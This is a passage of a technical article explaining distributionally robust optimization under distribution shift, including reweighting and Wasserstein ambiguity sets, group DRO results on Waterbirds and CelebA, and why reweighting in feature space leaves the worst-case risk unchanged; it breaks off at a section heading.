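# Robustness in learned feature space: what it guarantees under distribution shift

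## Distribution shift, worst-case training and learned features

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Standard training assumes the two match, and accuracy usually falls when they do not. One family of remedies, worst-case training, searches a collection of possible future datasets for the one on which the model does worst and improves the model there. Some versions search by perturbing the model's internal features, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and prediction. Latent adversarial training similarly perturbs the hidden activations of language models. What such training implies about new data depends on how perturbations of the features relate to changes in the world.

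### A classifier trained on photographs

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a classifier trained on photographs recognizes objects in drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers filtered a web collection down to about 57 million natural photographs and used them to train CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. The model named the right class for 39.7% of test photographs but only 17.8% of renditions. They trained another CLIP model on a set of the same size, with 13 million of the photographs replaced by renditions. That model scored 39.0% on photographs and 40.8% on renditions. Most of the first model's shortfall therefore came from the lack of renditions in its training set, rather than from renditions being harder to classify.

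The problem is older than CLIP. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) collected 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard photographic dataset. They found that AlexNet, an early image network trained on the photographs, classified 12% of the sketches correctly. Today's models have seen many drawings because the web is full of them; renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection that Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered. There is still a gap, however. On a test of whether models recognize images after rotation, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports a true-positive rate of 99.0% on photographs and 84.8% on sketches for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to shift and how much to line drawings being harder, because there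 is no comparable model with a known training set.

Some notation makes the case precise. The labeled photographs are draws $(x, y)$ from a source distribution $P$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its label. The drawings come from a target distribution $Q$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the risk of a model $f$ under a distribution is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

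Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ exactly, because $P$ is known only through a finite sample. Empirical risk minimization, the default training method, picks the model with the lowest average loss on that sample. With enough data, a low average loss usually means a low source risk, but it implies nothing about $R_Q(f)$ unless $Q$ is related to $P$ in some way. Testing on held-out data does not expose this problem, because that data also comes from $P$.

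### Three ways for a distribution to change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given inputs, stays fixed. Under a Y|X-shift, which many authors call concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes.

The two kinds of shift often occur together. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would never buy again. After the training period, the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, its first campaign of that kind. The customers it attracted differed from the earlier ones, which is covariate shift. The relationship between one input and the outcome also reversed. Large discounts offered by email had been associated with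 customers leaving, but were now associated with customers staying. A neural network's score on the new customers fell from 0.729 to 0.676, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of leavers above stayers.

Class proportions can also change, which is usually called label shift. $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, as when wolves become rarer but look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x)$ then changes too. Suppose a certain blurry silhouette appears in a tenth of dog photographs and a tenth of wolf photographs. If the animals are equally common, the silhouette is a wolf with probability 1/2. If dogs outnumber wolves nine to one, the probability is 1/10. The table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists $P(y \mid x)$ among the things that change under label shift. Label shift is therefore strictly a Y|X-shift, one in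 which the change in $P(y \mid x)$ follows from the change in $P(y)$.

Separating covariate shift from Y|X-shift requires inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make this explicit with a model that predicts employment from census data. It reaches 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$ under each state's labels, and let $S$ be a distribution over the kinds of people common to both states. The rise in risk then splits into three parts:

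$$R_Q - R_P = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big).$$

The middle term measures the Y|X-shift, because only the labeling changes while the inputs stay fixed. The outer terms measure the effect of changing the inputs under a fixed labeling. Separating these effects is useful in practice because they have different remedies. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help if Maryland merely has more people of a kind that is hard to predict, but a large middle term may require new labels from Maryland or additional input variables.

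Photographs and drawings have almost no inputs in common, so there is no $S$ to average over. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of Y|X-shift is ill-defined when the two distributions cover different inputs. Calling the move from photographs to drawings a covariate shift therefore relies on the judgment that a drawn tortoise is still a tortoise, which is reasonable but can't be confirmed from photographs alone, however many there are.

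### Encoder, head and features

Inputs that share no pixels may still share something inside the network. Cut the network at some layer, often the last one before the output. The part below the cut is the encoder $g$, which maps an input $x$ to a vector of features $z = g(x)$. The part above it is the head $h$, which maps features to a prediction, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. When $(x, y)$ is drawn from $P$, the pair $(g(x), y)$ has a distribution of its own, the feature distribution, written $P_g$ here. For a fixed encoder it determines the risk completely:

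$$R_P(h \circ g) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(h(z), y)].$$

If the drawings had the same feature distribution as the photographs, the classifier would do equally well on both, however much their pixels differed. The decomposition of Cai and colleagues also works with $z$ in place of $x$, in which case it measures whether the relation between features and labels stays the same from source to target.

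Pixel distance is a poor measure of distribution shift. For example, blurring an image changes each pixel only a little but greatly changes how the image looks. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a distance under which adding color to a grayscale picture counts as a small change. They therefore measured distance between features in the last hidden layer, citing evidence that distances between learned representations typically match differences in meaning.

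Some of the best-known evidence comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They distorted each small image patch in two ways and asked people which version looked closer to the original. Distances between the features of three standard image networks agreed with 67% to 69% of the judgments, and pixel distance agreed with 63.2%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so features closed between a third and a half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, which suggests that the benefit comes from training. But Zhang and colleagues chose small patches to keep high-level meaning out of the judgments, so their result concerns distortions such as blur, noise and compression, which are quite different from the change from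 a tortoise to a drawing of one.

Learned features do less well at capturing meaning itself. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to pick the odd one out of three images. When the images came from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority human choice between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance and 62% agreement among people. In one network, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because they shared texture, color or background. After the researchers fine-tuned the networks to imitate human similarity judgments, agreement rose to between 66% and 69%, and accuracy on several distribution-shift benchmarks also rose. The geometry of feature space therefore seems to matter under distribution shift, and ordinary training produces only part of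 the geometry one would want.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single source distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions against which the model is to be protected. It chooses the model whose highest risk over that set is lowest:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q'}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

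The inner supremum is the worst-case risk of $f$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by these two values always includes some implausible distributions. More recent work mostly uses sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance or divergence, called the radius, of a reference distribution. If the reference is the training sample and the radius is zero, DRO reduces to empirical risk minimization.

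The protection that DRO offers against shift fits on one line:

$$\text{if } Q \in \mathcal{U}, \text{ then } R_Q(f) \le \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}} R_{Q'}(f).$$

The inequality follows immediately because a supremum is at least as large as the value at any member of the set. It holds for every model, however it was trained; DRO training only tries to make the right-hand side small. A model may also do well on a target outside the set, but the inequality does not guarantee this. Because the mathematics is so simple, the value of the guarantee depends on three questions about the set.

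Coverage means that the set contains the target distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, ask that a good set contain the true distribution with high confidence and exclude pathological ones, and they derive from the sample size a radius that meets the first requirement. Their true distribution is the one that generated the training data. The radius accounts for having only a finite sample of photographs, and it can shrink as the sample grows. More photographs do not establish that the set covers the drawings. Wang and colleagues cite a known impossibility result: without some restriction on how source and target are related, no method can succeed in general. For shifted data, coverage is an assumption that one can test only with evidence about the shifts that occur.

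A bound on worst-case risk is vacuous if it is no better than what a trivial predictor achieves. Guessing uniformly among $K$ classes gives an error rate of $1 - 1/K$ and a cross-entropy loss of $\log K$. With a thousand classes, a guarantee that the error rate will not exceed 99.9% is vacuous because uniform guessing achieves that too.

A robust training method is conservative if it gives up accuracy to protect against distributions that will never occur. Suppose the target is in the uncertainty set, and a DRO model has a worst-case error of 40% over the set and an actual error of 30% on the target. If ordinary training would have given 20% error on the target, the user is worse off with the DRO model, even though the bound is far from vacuous. The guarantee covers only the DRO model, so detecting this loss requires comparing both models on the target.

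A set that does well on one of the three questions can do badly on another. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over images and labels, coverage is certain. But one of those distributions pairs each image with the label to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the worst-case cross-entropy of any model is at least $\log K$, and the model that attains this minimum gives every label equal probability on every image. A smaller set allows better models but makes coverage uncertain. Duan and colleagues consider it an open problem to design practically meaningful sets.

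Most work on distribution shift uses one of two families of sets of distributions. One is the reweighting set, which contains the distributions obtained by giving some source examples more weight and others less, as when one class or group of people becomes more common. Balls defined by an f-divergence are the standard example. If the source contains only photographs, so does every distribution in the set.

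A transport set contains the distributions obtained by moving the source's examples a limited distance, which can be measured between pixels or between features. Its standard form is the Wasserstein ball. Volpi and colleagues chose a transport set because its distributions can include inputs that the source never produces.

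## Sets that reweight the training data

Each distribution $Q$ in a reweighting set has a weight function $r(x,y) = dQ/dP$: an example with weight 3 is three times as common under $Q$ as under the source $P$. Weights are never negative, and they average 1 under $P$. The worst-case risk of a model $f$ is the highest weighted average of its losses that the set allows:

$$\sup_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

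Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the usual reason for training against such weights. Models that do well on average often do badly on hard inputs and minority groups, and the worst-case weights are largest on the examples with high losses.

### Three limits on the weights

The f-divergence ball limits how uneven the weights are overall. Take a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1) = 0$ (the literature writes $f$, which here denotes the model). The divergence and the ball of radius $\delta$ are

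$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(r(x,y))], \qquad \mathcal{U}_\phi = \{Q \ll P : D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P) \le \delta\},$$

where $Q \ll P$ means that $Q$ gives no probability to anything that has none under $P$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The worst-case weights in a KL ball grow exponentially with the loss. Choosing $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, which is simply the variance of the weights. Here the worst-case weights grow linearly with the loss, and as long as the radius is small enough to keep them all non-negative, the worst-case risk has a closed form:

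$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_{\chi^2}} R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The second term is there because the rise in risk equals the covariance between weights and losses, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

The subpopulation set caps each weight separately:

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha = \{Q \ll P : r(x,y) \le 1/\alpha\}.$$

The uncertainty set with parameter $\alpha$ contains exactly the distributions $Q$ for which $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$ for some distribution $Q'$, so each $Q$ describes a fraction $\alpha$ of the source $P$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-case risk is the average loss over the fifth of the examples with the highest loss. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

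Group DRO starts from known groups. If the source is a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, the set contains every other mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{group}} = \Big\{\sum_{k=1}^m q_k P_k : q_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k q_k = 1\Big\}, \qquad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}_{\text{group}}} R_Q(f) = \max_k R_{P_k}(f).$$

The worst-case risk is the risk on the worst group, because an average over groups cannot exceed its largest term.

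The first two sets cover any sufficiently mild change in proportions. The change may be a covariate shift, a label shift or a Y|X-shift, because the weights can depend on both the input and the label. However, reweighting can change the label probabilities at an input only if the source already contains that input with more than one label. The group set covers changes of any size in the proportions of the named groups, but it assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same.

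The radius determines how large a shift the set covers. A subpopulation that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the source has weight $1/\alpha$ on its own examples and 0 elsewhere, so its chi-squared divergence from the source is $1/\alpha - 1$ and its KL divergence is $\log(1/\alpha)$. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 therefore contains every subpopulation that makes up at least half the source, and covering those that make up at least a fifth requires a radius of 4.

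None of these sets contains inputs outside the source's support, because any weight multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. Training methods are more restricted, since they can only reweight the examples in the training sample.

### Worst-case error rates

For a classifier, the loss that usually matters is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate $e$. Under the subpopulation set, the worst distribution puts the maximum weight $1/\alpha$ on every error. Under the chi-squared ball, the variance of the loss is $e(1-e)$. The worst-case error rates are therefore

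$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)},$$

with the second formula holding until it reaches 1, at $e = 1/(1+\delta)$.

A classifier with an error rate of 4% has a worst-case error of 20% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and about 23.6% with $\delta = 1$. For a classifier with an error rate of 2%, these fall to 10% and 16%. Both formulas rise with $e$ until they reach 1, and neither depends on anything else about the classifier, so minimizing the worst-case error is the same as minimizing the ordinary error, which training without DRO already tries to do.

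The worst-case error over the subpopulation set can be the same whether or not a classifier's errors are concentrated in a minority, which is odd for a method meant to protect minorities. Suppose a fifth of the source belongs to a minority group. One classifier errs on 4% of each group. Another makes no errors on the majority and errs on 20% of the minority. Both have an ordinary error of 4% and a worst-case error of 20% over the subpopulation set with $\alpha = 0.2$. For the first classifier, the worst "subpopulation" consists of all its errors plus enough correct predictions to fill a fifth of the data, so its members may have nothing in common except the classifier's high error rate on them.

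### The theorems of Hu and colleagues

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this happens for f-divergence balls in general. Their first theorem applies to any type of model under the 0-1 loss. If a classifier's worst-case error is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case error exactly when it has a higher ordinary error. If a classifier's worst-case error is 1, every classifier with the same or a higher ordinary error also has a worst-case error of 1.

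The proof replaces the weights on all the errors by their average, and does the same for the correct predictions. This leaves the weighted loss unchanged because the loss takes only two values, and it does not raise the divergence because $\phi$ is convex. The worst case therefore depends on the classifier only through $e$. If $e$ increases, less extreme weights can give the errors the same total share, and the unused part of the radius allows that share to grow. The same argument works on a finite sample.

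The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so models are trained on other losses instead. The second theorem covers these replacements, including the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. It assumes that $\phi$ is differentiable, that the source distribution is known exactly, and that the model can be any measurable function. The loss must treat the classes symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, meaning that ordinary training with it would give the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label at each input. Under these assumptions, a DRO solution picks the source's most probable label wherever the worst-case distribution puts weight, and at least one DRO solution does so everywhere in the source.

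To see why, suppose that a DRO solution prefers a less probable label at some input. A calibrated loss makes the classifier follow the reweighted label probabilities, so the worst-case weights must favor that label. But the classifier's loss is higher on the more probable label, so moving some weight to it would raise the risk. The move would also make the weights more even, so it would not raise the divergence. This contradicts the assumption that the original weights were the worst case.

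The assumption of unlimited flexibility is strong. A small model has to trade errors in one region against errors in another, and DRO might change the trade. The third theorem covers this case. It applies to a finite sample and any model with a single real-valued output that is (sub)differentiable in its parameters, trained on a differentiable loss. Any stationary point of DRO training, where the gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss $\tilde\ell$:

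$$\frac{\partial \tilde\ell}{\partial \hat y} = w(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's output and $w$ is a non-negative function that never decreases. The reason is that the worst-case weights depend only on the size of the loss, so one can absorb them into the loss function. For classification, the steeper loss is usually just another calibrated loss, and one that reacts more strongly to outliers. For regression the same theorem is better news, because users there often care about the training loss itself, and DRO can make a model robust in terms of that loss.

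Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5, and their results agree with the theory. On Adult, a dataset of incomes from the American census, the error rate was 15.3% with ordinary training and 15.4% with DRO. On a satellite-image dataset, DRO raised the error rate from 25.2% to 30.8%, possibly because it is sensitive to outliers.

Despite these results, a DRO classifier may do better on a particular target, although its worst-case error over the ball gives no reason to expect this. The results also assume that a classifier is judged only by its errors. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) studies losses on predicted probabilities and finds that minimizing CVaR then moves probability from likely labels to labels with high losses. This could matter to a doctor who acts on a 5% risk. But the best prediction depends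 on the true label probabilities, and estimates of those are least reliable in the tail.

Randomized classifiers can also avoid this limitation. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) extended the first theorem to the subpopulation set but noted that it requires a deterministic classifier. For example, there could be five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. Each classifier alone has a worst-case error of 100% over subpopulations containing a tenth of the data, because it misclassifies a full tenth. Choosing one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but limits the chance of error on any example to 20%, so the worst-case error falls to 20%.

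### Restricting the weights to groups

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to give the weights less freedom. The user sorts the training data into categories, such as classes, subclasses or places of collection, and assumes that only the proportions of the categories will change. All examples in a category then share one weight. For a chi-squared ball of small radius, the worst-case risk becomes

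$$R_P(f) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_k p_k\,(R_{P_k}(f) - R_P(f))^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the source. The second term is zero for a classifier that errs on 4% of both majority and minority, and positive for one whose errors all fall on the minority. The first theorem no longer applies. On Adult, with the two classes as categories and a KL ball, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% under ordinary training to 19.1%, and the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. DRO without categories left the worst-case figure at 30.4%.

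Group DRO extends the idea by dropping the radius. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on three datasets in which some feature of the input usually matches the label but doesn't reliably predict it. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and a sentence with a word like "never" often does.

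The Waterbirds results also show why the groups are needed. An ordinary network reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. For a subpopulation set to include the waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ must be about 1.2%. The network's 2.7% average error exceeds this, so its worst-case error over the set is 100%. This bound is vacuous, whereas the actual error on the worst group was 40%.

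At first, knowing the groups did not help much either. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The poor results on rare groups came from overfitting. The networks had fitted nearly every training example in every group, so every weighted average of the losses was close to zero and changing the weights had little effect.

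Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by using a much larger penalty on the size of the parameters or by stopping training early. On CelebA, a penalty a thousand times the default raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 41.1% to 86.7%. The same penalty under ordinary training gave 37.8%, so the improvement required both the penalty and the group objective. Because small groups overfit more, they also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_k$ is the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, the test accuracies were as follows, where "upweighting" means sampling all groups equally often:

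| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, upweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Upweighting accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets. It fails on MultiNLI, apparently because it gives too much weight to a rare group that is easy to fit.

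*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory of why regularization matters so much. It considers a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the data, and any method that reaches zero training loss ends there, whatever example weights it used. The same holds approximately for very wide neural networks if the example weights settle at positive values. Regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, which the CelebA result also suggests.

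### Worst-group accuracy in 2025 and 2026

On these image benchmarks, methods that use group labels still score close to what they did in 2019. The comparison table in *SAGE* (2026) lists group DRO at 89.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It lists deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the encoder and retrains only the head on data with equal numbers from each group, at 92.9% and 88.3%. DFR's result on Waterbirds suggests that ordinary encoders already represent both the bird and the background, and that the original head relied too much on the background.

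Such tables mostly copy results from the original publications, and the results depend heavily on the setup. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted only heads, on features from a deliberately simple encoder. On Waterbirds, DFR reached 81.2%, group DRO 65.4% and ordinary training 51.0%. Group DRO originally trained the whole network, so comparing these results with published figures is not fair, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the method alone accounts for 90%.

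Octadion and colleagues also studied prediction sets, which list several labels when the model is unsure and should contain the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate confidence threshold for each group closed most of this kind of gap without retraining. With features from CLIP, it raised the worst group's coverage to 85.4%, about the same as DFR achieved with a single threshold (85.0%). Users who need reliable uncertainty more than accuracy may therefore do better to try separate thresholds before reweighted training.

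The need for group labels is a bigger practical obstacle. Whitening avoids it by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary linear heads are biased toward high-variance feature directions, where misleading cues such as backgrounds often lie. Whitening removes this bias and improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

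Another option is to estimate the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data. The method clusters TabPFN's features within each class, treats the clusters as groups, and applies group DRO to 0.016% of the parameters while keeping the encoder fixed. Average worst-group accuracy over five datasets rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Tuning the same parameters with the ordinary objective gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the worst-case objective. On census income data from three American states, the average gain was only about four points, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

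Even when the groups are correct, they protect only against changes in their proportions. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. Their method, which also allows for changes within each group, held up better.

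### Reweighting in feature space

Drawing the ball around the feature distribution $P_g$ instead of around $P$ changes nothing in a finite sample, provided no two examples have identical features and labels. Each example keeps its own weight and loss, so both balls allow the same weighted averages.

The result also holds when the encoder maps many inputs to the same features. Take any weights $r(x,y)$ in the input-space ball, and average them over all inputs that share the same features and label:

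$$\bar r(z,y) = \mathbb{E}_P[\,r(x,y) \mid g(x) = z,\, y\,].$$

The loss $\ell(h(g(x)),y)$ depends on $x$ only through $g(x)$, so it is the same for all the inputs in one of these averages. The weighted risk therefore does not change:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\,r(x,y)\,\ell(h(g(x)),y)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\,\bar r(z,y)\,\ell(h(z),y)\,].$$

By Jensen's inequality, averaging cannot raise the expected value of a convex function of the weights:

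$$\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\phi(\bar r(z,y))] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(r(x,y))] \le \delta.$$

The averaged weights therefore lie in the feature-space ball and give the same risk. In the other direction, any feature-space weights $s(z,y)$ give input-space weights $s(g(x),y)$ with the same divergence and the same risk. The two worst cases are equal:

$$\sup_{D_\phi(Q\|P)\le\delta} R_Q(h\circ g) \;=\; \sup_{D_\phi(Q'\|P_g)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim Q'}[\,\ell(h(z),y)\,].$$

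For example, suppose two equally common photographs of gulls have the same features, and the weights on them are 3 and 1. Replacing both weights with their average, 2, leaves the risk unchanged, because the head gives both photographs the same output, and halves their contribution to the chi-squared divergence. Unequal weights on the two photographs therefore use up part of the radius without changing the risk. Hu and colleagues use the same averaging step in their first theorem, where all that matters is whether each prediction is right or wrong.

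The equality also holds for the subpopulation set, because an average of weights no larger than $1/\alpha$ is also no larger than $1/\alpha$. It holds for group DRO with the same groups, because each group's risk is the same whether computed from inputs or from features. Clustering the features, as Kim and colleagues did, can affect the result, but only by changing the groups. The equality holds for every encoder, so it still holds when the encoder is trained along with the head.

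Feature space can change which targets the set covers. Averaging the weights can reduce a target's measured distance from the source, so a target outside the input-space ball may lie inside the feature-space ball. In the extreme case, an encoder might give drawings the same features as photographs of the same objects. The bound would then apply to drawings in feature space, with the same numerical value, even though they lie outside every reweighting set in pixel space. A target with features that no photograph produces would still lie outside the set.

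If the set only reweights examples, the choice of space therefore doesn't change the worst-case risk or the model that minimizes it. The choice does change both when the set moves examples, because two images can be far apart in pixels but close together in features, or the reverse.

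## Sets that move the training data

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show how badly a reweighting set can fit a mild shift. Their example is a camera that loses contrast, making dark pixels a little lighter and light pixels a little darker. They compare the gray levels of the low-contrast picture with those of the true scene and those of a picture too dark to make out. By KL divergence, the dark picture is closer to the low-contrast one (2.33) than the true scene is (5.05), so any KL ball around the low-contrast picture that contains the true scene also contains the dark picture. This happens because KL divergence compares the frequency of each gray level separately, without accounting for the similarity of neighboring levels. Wasserstein distance does account for it, and by that measure the true scene is closer (30.7,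 against 84.0 for the dark picture).

### Wasserstein distance

A coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$. It specifies how much probability to move from each point $x$ to each point $x'$, and the amounts must add up to $P$ at the start and $Q$ at the end. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

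At order 1, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved, and at order 2 it is the root mean square distance moved. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes $W_\infty$, the length of the longest move under the plan that makes that length as small as possible.

Suppose half the source examples lie at 0 on a line and half at 4. In one target, every example has moved up by 1. In another, half of the examples at 0 have moved to 4, so a quarter of all the examples have moved by 4.

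| Target | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the examples move by 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The second target is also a reweighting of the source, with weights of 1/2 at 0 and 3/2 at 4. The first target is outside every reweighting set because the source has no examples at 1 or 5.

The transport set of radius $\rho$ is the ball of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(Q,P) \le \rho$. At a given radius, the order-1 ball contains the order-2 ball, which contains the $W_\infty$ ball. For classifiers, most authors set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. Every distribution in the ball then has the same class proportions as the source, which rules out label shift. Each input also keeps its label however far it moves, so a large ball contains distributions in which pictures of wolves are labeled "dog".

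### The dual formula

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a duality formula reduces the search for the worst one to a separate search around each example. At order 2 it reads

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(f) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(f(x'),y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

It is easy to see that the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. Take any $Q$ in the ball and the cheapest plan $\pi$ for reaching it, whose mean squared distance is at most $\rho^2$. For any $\gamma \ge 0$, adding $\gamma$ times the unused part of this budget cannot lower the risk:

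$$R_Q(f) \le \gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(f(x'),y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big].$$

Moving each $x$ to the $x'$ that makes the bracket largest cannot lower the right-hand side, and it gives the expression in the formula. This bound holds for every $\gamma$, so it holds for the one that gives the lowest value. Equality is harder to prove, but Gao and Kleywegt do so for a very wide class of spaces and losses.

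Researchers usually call the inner supremum the adversary. For each example, it selects the input that maximizes the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance from the example. The penalty $\gamma$ is the same for all examples, and the radius limits only the average squared distance, so examples whose loss rises steeply move far and the rest hardly move. A larger radius corresponds to a smaller $\gamma$.

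Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ training examples, there is one with at most $N+1$ points. Each example moves to a single new place, except that one may split between two. A worst-case distribution does not always exist. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data lie at a single point. Moving an ever smaller share of the probability ever farther away makes the risk approach its upper limit, but no distribution reaches that limit.

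For a small radius and a smooth loss, the formula has a simple approximation. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounds its error by a constant times $\rho^2$:

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(f) \approx R_P(f) + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\|^2\big]}.$$

The corresponding term for the chi-squared ball was $\sqrt{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$. Reweighting raises the risk when losses differ between examples, while transport raises it when the loss changes quickly around each example. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, reweighting can barely raise the risk, but the loss may still rise steeply a short distance from the examples.

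### The Lipschitz bound

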